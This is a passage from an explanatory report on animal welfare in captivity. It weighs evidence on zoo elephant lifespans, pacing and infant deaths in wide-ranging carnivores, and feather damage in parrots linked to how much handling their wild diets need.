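Censoring also explains why Amboseli has two median lifespans. People speared, shot or accidentally killed 142 of the females there. To estimate lifespans without such deaths, the team counted a female speared at 30 as alive until 30 and then dropped her from the calculation. This assumes she would otherwise have had the same chance of survival as other elephants her age.

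### Different problems in the two species

African elephant calves and juveniles died at about the same rate in zoos as in Amboseli, but females over ten died earlier in zoos. Adult survival in zoos improved over the decades, but by 2005 a zoo female's risk of death was still 2.8 times that of an Amboseli female of the same age, leaving out deaths caused by people. The confidence interval was wide (1.2 to 6.5).

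Asian adults also died earlier in zoos than in the timber camps, and the team detected no improvement over time. Many Asian calves died in their first year as well.

| Live-born female calves that died in their first year | European zoos | Comparison population |
|---|---|---|
| African, mother's first calf | 6 of 26 (23%) | 29 of 164 (18%) |
| African, later calves | 0 of 7 | 41 of 604 (7%) |
| Asian, mother's first calf | 6 of 16 (38%) | 34 of 257 (13%) |
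| Asian, later calves | 5 of 27 (19%) | 30 of 430 (7%) |

Stillbirths and premature births made the difference larger. Of 24 first pregnancies with a female calf in zoos, only ten (42%) produced a calf that was alive a year later, compared with 83% in the timber camps. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few births. The African figures offer limited reassurance, because a moderate increase in deaths could easily go undetected in a sample of 33 zoo calves. Infant mortality among African elephants in North American zoos has also been reported at around 40%, including stillbirths.

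Zoo females of both species had fewer calves and stopped breeding earlier than females in the comparison populations. According to the draft, the European populations would shrink by about 10% a year without imports under the conditions of the time. Some of the reduced breeding may have little to do with health, since many zoo females had few chances to meet a male.

### Obesity, stress, transfers and separation

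Clubb and colleagues suggested that obesity and stress were the most likely causes of the early deaths. In the draft, they report that adults in zoos were significantly fatter than adults in Africa and Asia, and that zoo-born Asian calves were heavier and fatter than calves in timber camps. In humans and many other species, obesity reduces fertility, raises the risk of stillbirth and shortens adult life, so it could explain much of the pattern. But the team did not test whether fatter zoo elephants died sooner than thinner ones.

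Campbell, Marolf and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, measured insulin, leptin, cortisol and other hormones in wild African elephants to give zoos a baseline for what is normal, partly because of growing concern that obesity contributes to infertility. The baseline can help keepers spot an abnormal animal, but it can't show how many years obesity shortens an elephant's life by.

The evidence for stress is more indirect. Asian females born in zoos died earlier as adults than those imported from the wild, although the imported ones were typically only about three and a half years old when they arrived and spent the rest of their lives in zoos. This suggests that the harm occurs before birth or in early infancy, perhaps because a stressed or overweight mother affects her calf. The team checked whether zoo-born elephants died earlier because they more often had first-time mothers or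 because they were born more recently, and neither explained the difference. Selection may also contribute, since weak calves may not have survived capture and shipping. It is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because high infant mortality in zoos should also have removed weak calves.

In Burma, wild-caught timber elephants do worse than captive-born ones. *Differences in age-specific mortality between wild-caught and captive-born Asian elephants* compared the two groups using records of 5,150 elephants of both sexes. The death rate of wild-caught elephants was twice as high in the first eight years after capture as it was later. Mirkka Lahdenperä, one of the researchers, told the Indian news site Firstpost that these elephants "carry the scars from their capture for a long, long time". This is the best evidence that severe stress can shorten an elephant's life. However, capture and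 taming in the timber industry are violent, so injuries may explain some of the deaths, and ordinary zoo life is not comparable.

Moving an elephant between zoos is a milder shock, but it breaks up the animal's relationships and puts it among strangers. Asian elephants had a 50% higher risk of death in the four years after a transfer than in later years. These transfers included the original journeys of wild-born elephants to a zoo, and there were too few African elephants to repeat the test.

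How long the effect lasts is uncertain. In the draft, the risk was higher for one year after a single move and for up to six years after a second. The researchers tried different cut-off years, which raises the chance that one will appear significant by accident. Zoos also don't choose animals for transfer at random. An elephant that fights with its group may be more likely both to be moved and to come to harm. The evidence justifies caution about transfers, but the figure of 50% could easily be wrong.

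Early separation from the mother is the explanation with the weakest statistical support. Daughters normally stay with their mothers for life, and in Amboseli, females that lost their mother before the age of nine survived less well until they began to breed. Asian calves that zoos separated from their mothers younger also tended to die sooner, but the result did not reach the usual threshold for significance. The draft reports a still weaker result and a sample of only 15 separated Asian calves, which is too few to establish an effect or rule out a large one.

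### What kills the calves

Post-mortem records show the causes of infant deaths more clearly than these statistical tests do. The draft lists prolonged labour, neglect by the mother, attacks by the mother or other elephants, and EEHV, a herpesvirus that mainly affects Asian elephants and can cause fatal internal bleeding in young animals.

*Elephant Endotheliotropic Herpesvirus Impact in the European Asian Elephant (Elephas maximus) Population* followed 247 Asian elephants born in European zoos between 1985 and 2020 that had survived their first month. Of these, 63 died during the study, 33 from the herpesvirus (EEHV). Only six of the 39 that developed the disease recovered. Because the study excluded the first month, its figures don't cover stillbirths or newborns that died of neglect or were killed by other elephants, which are a large part of the problem Clubb's team found.

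All these dangers can occur in one zoo. Fondation Franz Weber's *Expert Statement on Zurich Zoo elephant deaths* (2026) lists eight young elephants that died at Zurich Zoo after 2016. Two were newborns that failed to thrive, two died of injuries from other elephants, one died at four months after a leg injury, and three died of EEHV. The foundation campaigns against the zoo's elephant programme and chose a zoo with a bad record, so the list illustrates the causes of death but not how common they are.

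### The objections of 2008

Zoo biologists quickly disputed the low medians. In 2004, Kevin Willis of the Minnesota Zoo and Robert Wiese of the San Diego Zoo had estimated much longer average lifespans, at 33 years for African females and 44.8 for Asian females in North America, and 47.6 for Asian females in Europe. Willis told Milius, a reporter for *Science News*, that the 2004 study had combined wild-caught and zoo-born elephants and left out deaths in the first year of life.

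Both sets of figures can be correct, because the higher ones describe elephants that had already survived infancy, many of them in the wild, while the lower ones describe females born in zoos. Planning the care of an adult imported elephant requires the higher figures, and a zoo that wants to breed elephants needs the lower ones. Willis also accepted that African elephants probably still survived better in the wild than in zoos.

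A spokesman for the Association of Zoos and Aquariums, which represents American zoos, objected that the records reflected outdated practices. Georgia Mason, a co-author, agreed that care had changed, but pointed out that African females still faced a higher risk in 2005 and that no improvement had been detected in Asian ones. Her reply only partly answers the objection. The 2005 estimate for African elephants accounts for improvements in care, but the medians do not, and a real improvement in Asian elephants could have gone undetected because the numbers were small.

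Wiese objected to the comparison with Amboseli, telling Scientific American that life there was hardly idyllic, since people had killed 142 of the 1,089 females. Clubb's team had already reported a median lifespan of 35.9 years with those deaths included, still more than twice the zoo figure. According to the draft, Amboseli is also a modest standard. Its elephant population grew by 3.75% a year, while several protected reserves in South Africa recorded growth of 6% or more.

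Timber elephants are a stranger benchmark, because they are also captive and have to work. But their conditions differ from a zoo's in ways that may matter more than the work. They forage unsupervised in the forest for up to 14 hours a night, according to *Early reproductive investment, senescence and lifetime reproductive success in female Asian elephants*. They also mate with both captive and wild elephants, and nobody manages their breeding. *Reproductive cessation and post-reproductive lifespan in Asian elephants and pre-industrial humans* reports that they get basic veterinary care but must find their own food, and that they survive about as well as wild African elephants.

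If hard work shortens their lives, the comparison makes zoos look better than they should. The draft adds that well-managed captive elephants in southern India and Sri Lanka have a similar median lifespan (about 45 years for females) and infant mortality below 15%. The finding that elephants live shorter lives in zoos therefore does not depend on one unusual company's records.

### New records and a closer comparison

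In *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship*, Scherer, Bingaman Lackey and colleagues (2023) re-examined the finding that Asian elephants had not shared in the improvement, using Species360 records from European and North American zoos going back to 1910. Adult survival improved in both species over the whole period. From 1960 onwards, the improvement was clear in African elephants but fell just short of statistical significance in Asian elephants. The team suggests that the 2008 paper may have prompted many of the later studies of elephant welfare and changes in management.

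The latest analysis is more favourable to zoos. In July 2026, the Zoological Society of London (ZSL, 2026) announced the results of a study led by its researcher Fiona Sach, whose co-authors include Morgane Tidière, who led the comparison of 59 mammal species. The study covered more than 3,000 elephants and compared zoo records from 1960 to 1992 with records from 1992 to 2024. Life expectancy rose by up to 21% in females and up to 44% in males. In the later period, zoo elephants survived about as well as, or better than, elephants in Amboseli, in the Samburu reserves of northern Kenya and in Burma's timber camps.

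Survival improved most among young African elephants. Species360's *ZIMS in Research* reports that infant survival rose by 6% in African females and 7% in African males, but by only 1% in Asian females. The researchers think larger enclosures, softer floors, better veterinary care and more natural groups probably contributed. But all these changed at around the same time, so comparing two periods cannot separate their effects.

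Chris Lewis, in *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, disputes what the study shows. He works for Born Free, a charity that wants to phase out elephants in British zoos. His comparison of life expectancies of 30 to 40 years in zoos with the greatest ages elephants reach in the wild is weak, because the average in any population is far below its maximum. A stronger argument is that infant survival in the later period was still below that of the comparison populations for African females and for Asian elephants of both sexes.

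Lewis also objects that the study counts deaths caused by people in the African comparison populations. In the 2008 paper, counting these deaths lowered the median lifespan in Amboseli from 56.0 to 35.9 years. Samburu is an even easier standard for zoos to meet. *Comparative Demography of an At-Risk African Elephant Population* reports that an average of 4.71% of the elephants there died each year over 14 years, including 14.1% in 2010, at the end of a severe drought. The average before the drought was 2.82%.

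African elephants in zoos now survive as well as wild ones, but probably not as well as wild elephants would if people didn't kill them. The highest life expectancy in the new study, 40 years for Asian females, is well below Amboseli's median of 56. Infant deaths lower an average more than a median, so the two measures are not directly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. By the study's figures, Asian adults in zoos now survive as well as timber elephants, but their calves still die at higher rates.

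It is less clear whether zoo-born Asian females still die younger than imported ones. ZSL and Species360 give results by species and sex but not by place of birth. Lewis cites a 2021 report by the UK's Elephant Welfare Group, which found that so many captive-born elephants died young that their median lifespan was below 20 years. Sach's team cautions that the full effect of recent changes will take decades to appear. An elephant born in 1992 was only 32 when the records ended, so nearly all zoo elephants that have reached old age grew up under the earlier standards.

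### The species or its care

Elephants born in timber camps live about as long as wild ones, despite their work, which is strong evidence that elephants can live long lives under human control. At least some of the early deaths in zoos must therefore come from conditions there. The improved survival of African adults in zoos since 1960 also supports this, because the species has not changed in that time but its care has.

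Zoos can change an elephant's diet and flooring, transfer it between zoos less often, and keep daughters with their mothers. It is much harder to provide long nights of foraging in a forest and a free choice of companions. The UK report found an average of 2.7 adult females in a group, compared with six to 60 elephants in wild groups. It also found foot problems in 74% of elephants and stereotypic behaviour in about a third, so other signs of poor welfare remain even though elephants are living longer. Elephants need space and company as a species, but whether that need leads to harm depends on what a zoo provides.

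Other difficulties are more clearly part of the species' biology. As with orcas, even a small rise in the adult death rate shortens the average life by many years. Asian calves are also vulnerable to a virus that kills most that fall ill. Better housing may do little against that disease, which could be one reason infant survival has improved so much less in Asian elephants than in African ones.

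## Carnivores that range widely in the wild

Carnivores are much better than elephants for testing whether a species' life in the wild predicts how it copes with captivity, because zoos keep too few kinds of elephant to compare. The carnivore order has more than 280 species, from foxes with small territories to polar bears that cross huge areas of sea ice. For over twenty years, researchers have been testing whether the species that roam most widely in the wild do worst in zoos.

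Captive carnivores do most of their pacing, or route-tracing, just before meals, and pace less when keepers make them search or work for food. The usual explanation for the pacing used to be that the animals were frustrated hunters, and many zoo staff planned enrichment accordingly. Veasey (2020), in *Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals?*, cites a review in which 79% of enrichment studies on land carnivores involved food or artificial prey.

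In 2003 Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason, then at Oxford, tested this explanation against two others: that carnivores may suffer because they cannot range widely, or because they cannot defend a territory. Clubb spent three years going through behaviour studies from about 40 zoos, as Milius (2003) reported in *Science News*. The pair compiled records for 33 species and compared them with data on home range, daily travel, foraging and hunting in the wild.

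Species that travel far each day, and large species with large home ranges, spent the most time on stereotypic behaviour. More infants died in species with large ranges and long daily journeys, and in territorial species. Hunting and foraging did not predict either outcome. According to Scientific American's *Zoo Life Problematic for Peripatetic Carnivores*, a typical polar bear enclosure is a millionth the size of the smallest range the species uses in the wild. Clubb and Mason concluded that zoos should either fundamentally improve how they keep wide-ranging carnivores or gradually stop keeping them.

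Milius called the survey controversial. Because wide-ranging carnivores also tend to be heavier, need more energy and live at lower densities than other carnivores, a zoo that wanted to act on the finding could not tell whether to give its bears more space, more exercise or something else.

### A second look with more animals

*Stereotypic route-tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range sizes* (Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues, 2016) added ten years of behaviour studies to the earlier data, which raised the number of animals with stereotypic behaviour from about 270 to 450. The team analysed only the 23 species with at least five such animals, and measured the share of observation time that these animals spent on stereotypic behaviour. This share varied widely between species, with a median of 55% for grey seals and 0.16% for red foxes.

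Home range again predicted route-tracing, even after the researchers controlled for body mass. Daily travel distance also predicted it, but only until they included home range in the same model. The slope then became slightly negative, so species that travelled further each day seemed to pace less than others with a similar range.

The researchers also found some new support for the hunting explanation. Species that chase their prey over long distances, such as cheetahs, spent more time route-tracing. But they had chase distances for only five species with enough data, and they advise caution.

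The finding on infant deaths did not replicate in the new database, which covered more than 25,000 births. Over 8,900 of these infants died before they were 30 days old. Species with large home ranges lost no more of their young than others, and if anything slightly fewer. Only body mass predicted infant deaths, possibly only because keepers can find and count large infants more easily.

Kroshko and colleagues could not tell whether the 2003 result was a fluke or they had missed a real effect. They had no newer death rates for the original species, because the yearbook that supplied most of the figures stopped publishing them in 2000. The change in the result must therefore come from the added species, the revised data on wild behaviour or the new analysis, rather than from better care.

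The team had also hoped to find out how confinement leads to pacing. Animals may pace because they are frustrated, in which case the effect of home range should be strongest in animals caught as adults, which have known life in the wild. Alternatively, growing up in a small space may impair brain development, in which case the effect should be strongest in animals raised in captivity. To compare the two groups, the team needed to know where each animal was born. They wrote to zoos and to researchers who had run earlier studies, but could find this out for only about 15% of the animals, so they abandoned the test.

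### Twelve things that might explain the effect of home range

In the University of Guelph's *Enhancing Animal Welfare in Captivity* (2024), Mason writes that later studies found the link with home range was more complicated than it first appeared. Bandeli and colleagues therefore tried to find out which aspect of ranging widely matters. They compiled twelve traits that might go with a large home range and checked whether any predicted problems in captivity better than home range itself.

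Their data covered route-tracing in 456 animals of 27 species and deaths among 13,518 zoo-born young. The behaviour records in the accompanying dataset, *Data and code for* (2023), date from 1950 to 2016, and the deaths occurred from 2010 to 2019.

Four of the twelve traits had no clear link with home range, so the researchers dropped them: the energy needs of the whole social group, a meat-based diet, the share of the diet that the animal hunts for itself, and the size of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. The table shows how well each of the other eight predicted route-tracing on its own. The percentages are adjusted with a small deduction for each trait in the model, so a trait with no predictive value can score below zero.

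| Trait in the wild | Variation in route-tracing it accounts for | Species |
|---|---|---|
| Day-to-year travel ratio | 63% | 19 |
| Whether predators kill adults | 20% | 18 |
| Energy needs of one animal | 16% | 22 |
| Productivity of the habitat | 5%, not significant | 24 |
| Body mass | 4%, a weak trend | 24 |
| Population density | 4%, a weak trend | 17 |
| Daily travel distance | −5%, not significant | 19 |
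| Territoriality | not tested, as only two species were not territorial | |

Across 23 species, home range alone accounted for 18% of the variation. The day-to-year travel ratio accounted for much more, although daily travel distance, one of its two components, predicted nothing on its own.

### How the ratio works

The ratio compares the distance an animal travels in a day with the size of the area it uses in a year. To put all species on the same footing, the researchers treat every home range as a circle. A circle with area A has a circumference of 2√(πA), which serves as a deliberately low estimate of how far the animal travels in a year. If d is the distance it travels in a day, then

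ratio = d / (2√(πA))

Polar bears in the Davis Strait, between Canada and Greenland, used an average of 101,775 square kilometres a year in the 1990s. They averaged 0.53 kilometres an hour, or about 12.7 kilometres a day. A circle of that area has a circumference of about 1,131 kilometres, so the ratio of daily distance to circumference for these bears is 0.011. At this pace, a bear would need almost three months to walk once around its range.

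The red fox has a ratio of 1.17, meaning that it travels 1.17 times the circumference of its range each day. For a range of 4 square kilometres (a figure chosen for illustration), the circumference is about 7.1 kilometres and the fox travels about 8.3 kilometres a day. Scimex's *Polar bear's nomadic lifestyle makes zoo life a bore* calls such species homebodies, because they may criss-cross the same small territory several times a day.

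| Species | Day-to-year travel ratio | Days needed to travel the circumference |
|---|---|---|
| Polar bear (Davis Strait) | 0.01 | 89 |
| Giant panda | 0.04 | 25 |
| Wolf | 0.08 | 12 to 13 |
| American mink | 0.36 | 3 |
| Coyote | 0.86 | just over 1 |
| Red fox | 1.17 | less than 1 |

A low ratio is typical of itinerant species, which use a small part of their range at a time and move on several times a year. Itinerant species can have small ranges. The giant panda's median home range is only 7.6 square kilometres, but pandas cover a tiny part of it each day and move between sites as the protein content of the bamboo changes.

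Bandeli and colleagues give the circumference of the panda's range as 2.83 kilometres, which is impossibly small. The formula gives 2√(π × 7.6), or about 9.8 kilometres, and a circle has the shortest border of any shape with that area. With the correct circumference, a ratio of 0.04 means that a panda travels about 390 metres a day. The error does not necessarily affect the ratio, which the dataset calculates from the area and the daily distance. It does not affect the main results, because those analyses did not include pandas.

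### What the ratio predicted

Several traits in the first table are related to each other, so the researchers put each of the five that showed at least a weak link with route-tracing into a model with home range. Body mass, energy needs and population density no longer predicted route-tracing, but the danger from predators and the travel ratio still did. Species with predators also tend to cover more of their range each day, and when the researchers put both traits and home range into one model, with 13 species, only the ratio and home range still predicted route-tracing. Without the polar bear, the apparent effect of home range disappeared, while the effect of the ratio remained.

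If two species have home ranges of the same size, their ratios can differ only if one travels further each day. On these results, the one that travels further should pace less, whereas a frustrated need for exercise would make it pace more. The negative slope for daily distance in the 2016 analysis fits this, but is weak support because the two studies share many of their records.

The ratio also predicted deaths before the age of one, but home range did not. The ratio accounted for 13% of the variation in these deaths across 22 species, and for 28% of the variation that remained after the researchers allowed for how helpless each species' newborns are.

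In zoos, under 26% of red fox cubs die in their first year, compared with estimates of 39% to 76% in the wild. For polar bears, the figure is 51.7% in zoos and about 45% in the wild, even though zoo cubs are safe from starvation. Grey seals do worst, with 63% of zoo-born pups dying within a year, compared with roughly 40% to 60% in the wild. The ratio is one explanation for such differences, but much of the variation in deaths remains unexplained.

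### Weak points in the evidence

The gap between 18% and 63% probably exaggerates how much more the ratio explains than home range does, because the two figures come from different sets of species and from models that correct to different degrees for shared ancestry. When the researchers added home range to the model with the ratio, again using 19 species, the figure fell from 63% to 42%. The penalty for adding a trait could have lowered it only to about 60%. The rest of the drop probably reflects a stronger correction for ancestry, which changes how much variation there is for the traits to explain.

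With so few species, each one can also make a large difference. Leaving out the polar bear lowers the ratio's share from 63% to 44%, while leaving out the Eurasian lynx raises it to 69%. The result holds in both cases, but the polar bear's own value is uncertain. Kroshko and colleagues put its median at 30% of observation time, based on 26 animals, whereas Bandeli and colleagues, with five more years of studies, put it at 52%. If the estimate for the most influential species can change that much, the figures for species with only five or six animals could easily be wrong.

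Most of the tests were one-tailed, meaning they checked for an effect only in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value. This makes no practical difference to the link between the ratio and pacing, where p is below 0.0001, but it matters more for infant deaths. In the simplest model of those deaths, the p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.055 in an ordinary two-tailed test. It falls to about 0.016 after allowing for the helplessness of newborns, but rises to nearly 0.1 if polar bears are then left out. The researchers also tested seven other traits against the same deaths, which increases the chance that one would appear to matter by accident. The ratio is a fairly convincing predictor of pacing but only a possible predictor of infant deaths.

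Because scientists tend to recruit animals that already pace, both teams counted only affected animals and measured how much of their time they spent pacing. A species in which one animal in twenty paces for half the day therefore scores as badly as one in which every animal does. In zoo primates, severity in affected animals correlates with the average across all animals, but it is unclear whether this is true of carnivores. Differences in cover and feeding enrichment, at least, did not explain the 2023 result.

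Observing ordinary zoo animals avoids the problem of recruitment. *Impacts of natural history and exhibit factors on carnivore welfare* (Miller, Ivy and colleagues, 2019) used observations and zoo records for 80 animals of 34 species. Bandeli and colleagues report that this study found a trend for wide-ranging species to pace more, and that these species produced fewer live young per mated female. However, *Comparative Methods and Carnivore Welfare* (2015) reports that diet explained differences in welfare and home range did not. This conference abstract also covers 34 species at two institutions and may describe an earlier stage of the same work. The 2019 study averaged fewer than three animals per species, so unusual individuals could have shaped its results. Bandeli and colleagues expect the travel ratio to predict breeding better than home range does, but they have not tested this.

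A single value per species can hide large differences between populations. Veasey points out that Clubb and Mason used a home range of 48 square kilometres and a daily distance of 8.07 kilometres for all tigers, which gives a ratio of 0.33, close to the mink's. Amur tigers, which live in the Russian Far East, sometimes use more than 2,500 square kilometres and average 13.5 kilometres a day in good conditions. For an Amur tiger with such a large range, the ratio is below 0.08, about the same as a wolf's. If the theory is correct, Amur tigers should pace more than tropical tigers in similar enclosures. Zoos keep both, but nobody seems to have checked this.

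Wolves and coyotes would make another good test, since they are close relatives with very different ratios. Bandeli and colleagues predict that coyotes will do well in captivity and that wolves will pace more and lose more young. In the older data, median infant mortality in the first 30 days was 44% for coyotes and 20% for wolves, the opposite of the predicted pattern, but the coyote figure comes from only 30 births. The 2016 finding on hunting also leads to the opposite prediction for pacing, because coyotes chase their prey over long distances. Neither team had usable figures for pacing in coyotes, so a study of coyotes and wolves in similar enclosures could help decide between the two explanations.

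### Control, novelty or mental challenge

If itinerant species really do cope worst, they must lack something that an itinerant life provides. Bandeli and colleagues suggest three candidates.

An animal that moves from place to place regularly decides whether to stay or leave, which way to go and where to settle next. A zoo makes most of these decisions for it, so lack of control may be the problem. If so, pacing might be a repeated attempt to move on. Zoos could connect several enclosures and let the animal choose between them, or let it operate a shower, a heater or a screen that hides it from visitors.

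Moving on also brings an animal to new places. If a captive animal misses that novelty, its problem is closer to boredom. Keepers could move it between enclosures, change the planting with the seasons or introduce unfamiliar objects and smells. The animal would not need to choose these changes.

The third candidate is mental challenge. An animal that moves from place to place has to remember where food and shelter are, work out when they will be available and find its way between them. Puzzles, training or a maze could provide similar challenges, even in an enclosure that never changed.

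All three explanations imply that making an enclosure larger may not help much by itself. Captive carnivores already walk long distances. Veasey cites a study of 38 captive tigers in which some individuals covered up to 19 kilometres in six hours, further than wild Amur tigers usually go in a day. Captive mink can pace more than four times the distance that wild mink typically travel. These animals get plenty of exercise, but they get it by repeating the same route. Enlarging an enclosure also adds little space compared with a natural range. If a polar bear's enclosure is a millionth the size of its natural range, doubling it gives the bear only two millionths.

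However, tigers in smaller enclosures tend to pace more than tigers in larger ones. Veasey argues that a larger enclosure usually gives an animal more to investigate and decide about, and that this matters more than the area. This is plausible, but the studies he cites do not rule out a benefit from the space itself.

Bandeli and colleagues go further and write that neither extra space nor foraging enrichment will tackle the root of the problem. This claim is stronger than a comparison of species can support. Reviews of enrichment experiments suggest that giving carnivores more opportunities to hunt or forage roughly halves route-tracing on average. A food puzzle may also help because it offers novelty and mental work as well as food.

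### What experts think tigers need

Veasey asked tiger experts what matters most to the animals. In 2018, twelve experts met at Korkeasaari Zoo in Helsinki to assess the needs of Amur tigers for a new enclosure. They rated 26 behaviours and mental processes from 1 to 5 on up to twelve criteria, such as how much an activity affects survival, how much time wild tigers spend on it and how tigers react when they cannot do it. Veasey's formula then combined the ratings into one score for each activity.

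| Activity | Score |
|---|---|
| Foraging (looking for chances to get food) | 87.0 |
| Walking | 83.0 |
| Exploring unfamiliar areas | 79.8 |
| Chasing prey | 79.0 |
| Patrolling and marking a territory | 78.6 |
| Making choices | 78.0 |
| Killing prey | 77.2 |
| Learning | 76.8 |
| Solving problems | 70.7 |
| Swimming | 40.6 |
| Bathing | 25.1 |

Foraging scored higher than any other activity in adult tigers, including sleeping and eating. Veasey thinks this supports the idea that ranging matters more than the kill, since foraging includes navigation, gathering information and deciding where to look. Swimming and bathing scored low, although zoos routinely give tigers pools.

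The scores give little reason to favor control, novelty or mental challenge over the other two. The closest activities to these were making choices, exploring and solving problems, which scored within ten points of each other. Activities with a large mental component averaged 76.3 and those involved in catching and eating prey averaged 78.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. The scores are also opinions, given by experts who mostly worked with captive tigers and who had toured the zoo and heard a summary of the research the day before.

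Veasey proposes a maze of planted paths with electronic gates that open and close to change the route. A tiger would choose its way at each junction, find food or a resting place at the end, and learn which scents mark which journeys. The maze might well reduce pacing, but it would provide control, novelty and mental challenge at once, so a reduction would not show which of them the tiger had been missing.

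To separate the effects of control and novelty, a zoo could give one young bear a gate it can open at any time, leading to areas that keepers regularly change. A second bear would have the same areas, but its gate would open only when the first bear opened its own. Both would encounter the same number of new things, but only the first would choose when. A third bear could get puzzles in an enclosure that stayed the same. The experiment would need many bears in each group, and few zoos have more than a handful. Some zoos already use one or more of these approaches, but as of 2023 nobody had compared how well they work.

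### Long lives despite the pacing

The evidence on survival after the first year is much more favourable to zoos, since every carnivore species that Tidière and colleagues compared lived longer there than in the wild. But animals that live long can still pace a great deal, and a polar bear that paces in a zoo typically spends about half of its observed time doing so.

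## Feeding habits, company and intelligence

Hunting habits did little to explain which carnivores pace, but feeding habits are a much better guide to which species of parrots and hoofed animals have problems. Parrots that live on nuts and insects in the wild are more likely to damage their feathers as pets, and hoofed animals that browse on leaves and twigs are especially prone to stereotypic behaviour.

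Keepers usually give these animals food that takes little time to eat. Wild parrots spend four to six hours a day searching for, choosing and handling food, while captive ones usually finish eating in less than an hour. The shorter feeding time is a problem if foraging is a behavioural need, because a well-fed parrot will then still want to search, crack and peel.

### Working for food that is free

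Researchers can test this by offering an animal the same food in a bowl and in a container that takes some work to empty. An animal that only wants to eat should always choose the bowl. In the 1960s a researcher named Jensen found that rats sometimes chose to work instead, and others have since seen the same in pigs, giraffes, grizzly bears, chimpanzees and starlings. Biologists call this contrafreeloading.

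*Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* (van Zeeland, Schoemaker and Lumeij, 2023) reports a four-week experiment in the Netherlands in which 21 grey parrots from a sanctuary could eat freely from bowls or work for the same food. Ten had been damaging their feathers for at least a year, and the other eleven had healthy plumage. Each bird lived alone in a cage with two food bowls and two plastic pipes, which had holes through which it could pick out pellets. Every morning, caretakers put 60 grams of identical pellets in each bowl and each pipe. Each bird ate about 68 grams a day, so the two bowls held more than enough.

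The healthy birds took 39% of their food from the pipes and spent half their foraging time there, while the birds with damaged feathers took 21% of their food and spent 21% of their time there. These shares stayed stable over the four weeks, so the novelty of the pipes is unlikely to explain them.

The researchers conclude that foraging is a behavioural need in parrots, but the evidence is not so clear. When fresh food arrived, the birds mostly ate from a bowl first and from the pipes later. Six of the 21 took less than 5 grams a day from the pipes or ignored them, although the paper's summary says that every bird worked for food. Some researchers use the term contrafreeloading only when an animal earns more than half its food, and the average healthy bird earned less than that. In another study, orange-winged Amazon parrots opened wooden cubes to get extra-large pellets but not to get ordinary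 ones. Parrots seem willing to work for part of their food if they are not hungry and the work is easy or interesting.

The birds may also work for reasons that have little to do with a need to forage. An animal that keeps checking a second source of food will know where to go if the first runs out, so the behaviour could be a way of gathering information. Or the birds may have been bored. Their cages contained perches and newspaper to chew but no toys, so the pipes were among the few interesting things in them.

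Calling a behaviour a need also implies that an animal suffers when it cannot perform it, and preference tests do not measure that suffering. Among the ten birds with damaged feathers, the plumage of those that spent more time at the pipes tended to improve more (r = 0.56), but with so few birds the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The direction of cause is also unclear, because frustrated foraging may lead to feather damage, but years of feather damage may also be accompanied by brain changes that make a bird less interested in foraging.

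An earlier experiment by Meehan and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it used young Amazon parrots. Parrots that could forage kept their feathers in better condition than parrots that couldn't, but their feathers got worse when they lost the chance to forage. This is better evidence that parrots need to forage than the choice between bowls and pipes, because taking the activity away visibly harmed them.

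### Diet and feather damage in 50 parrot species

If a lack of food handling causes feather damage, species that handle their food most in the wild should damage their feathers most in captivity. Parrots are a good way to test this idea because about 50 million live in captivity, roughly as many as in the wild, and species differ greatly. Up to 40% of captive grey parrots damage their feathers, while Senegal parrots rarely do in similar conditions.

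For *Nature calls*, Mellor and colleagues surveyed parrot owners online for 15 months and obtained usable data on 1,378 birds of 50 species. For each species, they calculated the share of birds that damaged their feathers, the share with other oral stereotypic behaviour, such as biting the cage bars, and the share with stereotypic behaviour of the head or whole body, such as route-tracing. Feather damage affected 20.8% of the birds. Whole-body forms were the most common type and occurred in 45 of the 50 species.

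Few owners bred their birds, so the researchers took hatch rates, measured as chicks hatched per pair per year, from a 1991 census of private breeding collections in the United States. The census covered 10,255 pairs of 115 species. The researchers adjusted the rates for the number of eggs each species normally lays in a year. The census is old, but a present-day breeder rated the species independently and the researchers considered the figures still relevant.

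They then used the phylogenetic comparative method to test whether species' traits in the wild predicted each of these four outcomes. The table shows each trait's partial R², the share it explains of the variation that the other factors in the model leave unexplained.

| Trait in the wild | Whole-body stereotypic behaviour | Feather damage | Other oral stereotypic behaviour | Hatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
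| Share of diet that needs much handling | 0.01 | 0.16, significant | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Share of diet that needs much searching | 0.02 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Brain size relative to body size | 0.19, significant | 0.02 | 0.26, significant | under 0.01 |
| Number of new feeding methods reported | 0.02 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Largest feeding group | 0.03 | 0.10, in the opposite direction to the prediction | under 0.01 | 0.02 |

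Nuts, tree seeds and invertebrates need much handling, because a parrot has to crack, peel or pull them apart with its beak. Fruit and nectar are hard to find, so they count towards searching but not handling. Only handling predicted feather damage. This suggests that the problem is not simply that captive parrots have too little to do, since searching also fills the day.

The result fits the idea that parrots use the same movements on their own feathers that they would use on a nut or a beetle. But captive diets may also lack something that nuts and insects contain, such as fibre or certain nutrients, and parrots might eat feathers to make up for it, as hens sometimes appear to do. The survey cannot separate the two explanations, because species that crack nuts also eat them, but a trial could, by giving some birds whole nuts and others the same nuts already cracked.

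There are some reasons for caution about these numbers. Nobody had measured how long most of these species spend handling food, so the researchers inferred it from what each species eats. They also ran nearly 40 tests, of which about two should be significant by accident even if none of the traits matters. How easily chance could produce a given result depends on its t-value, which follows from the partial R²:

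partial R² = t² / (t² + df)

If all 50 species were in the model, the degrees of freedom (df), which are the number of species minus the number of terms in the model, were about 45. A partial R² of 0.26 then gives a t-value of about 4, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand tests. A partial R² of 0.16 gives a t-value of about 2.9, which chance would produce about once in 200. Even with nearly 40 tests, the link between brain size and oral stereotypic behaviour is hard to attribute to chance, but the link between handling and feather damage is less secure. Both results held when the researchers left out each species in turn, and Meehan's experiment gives the handling result some independent support.

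None of the traits in the table predicted hatch rates. The researchers suspect that stress affects breeding but that the many other influences, such as inbreeding and artificial incubation, hid its effect. Threatened species hatched fewer chicks only in a model that also included group size, and that result depended on just two species.

### Hoofed animals that browse

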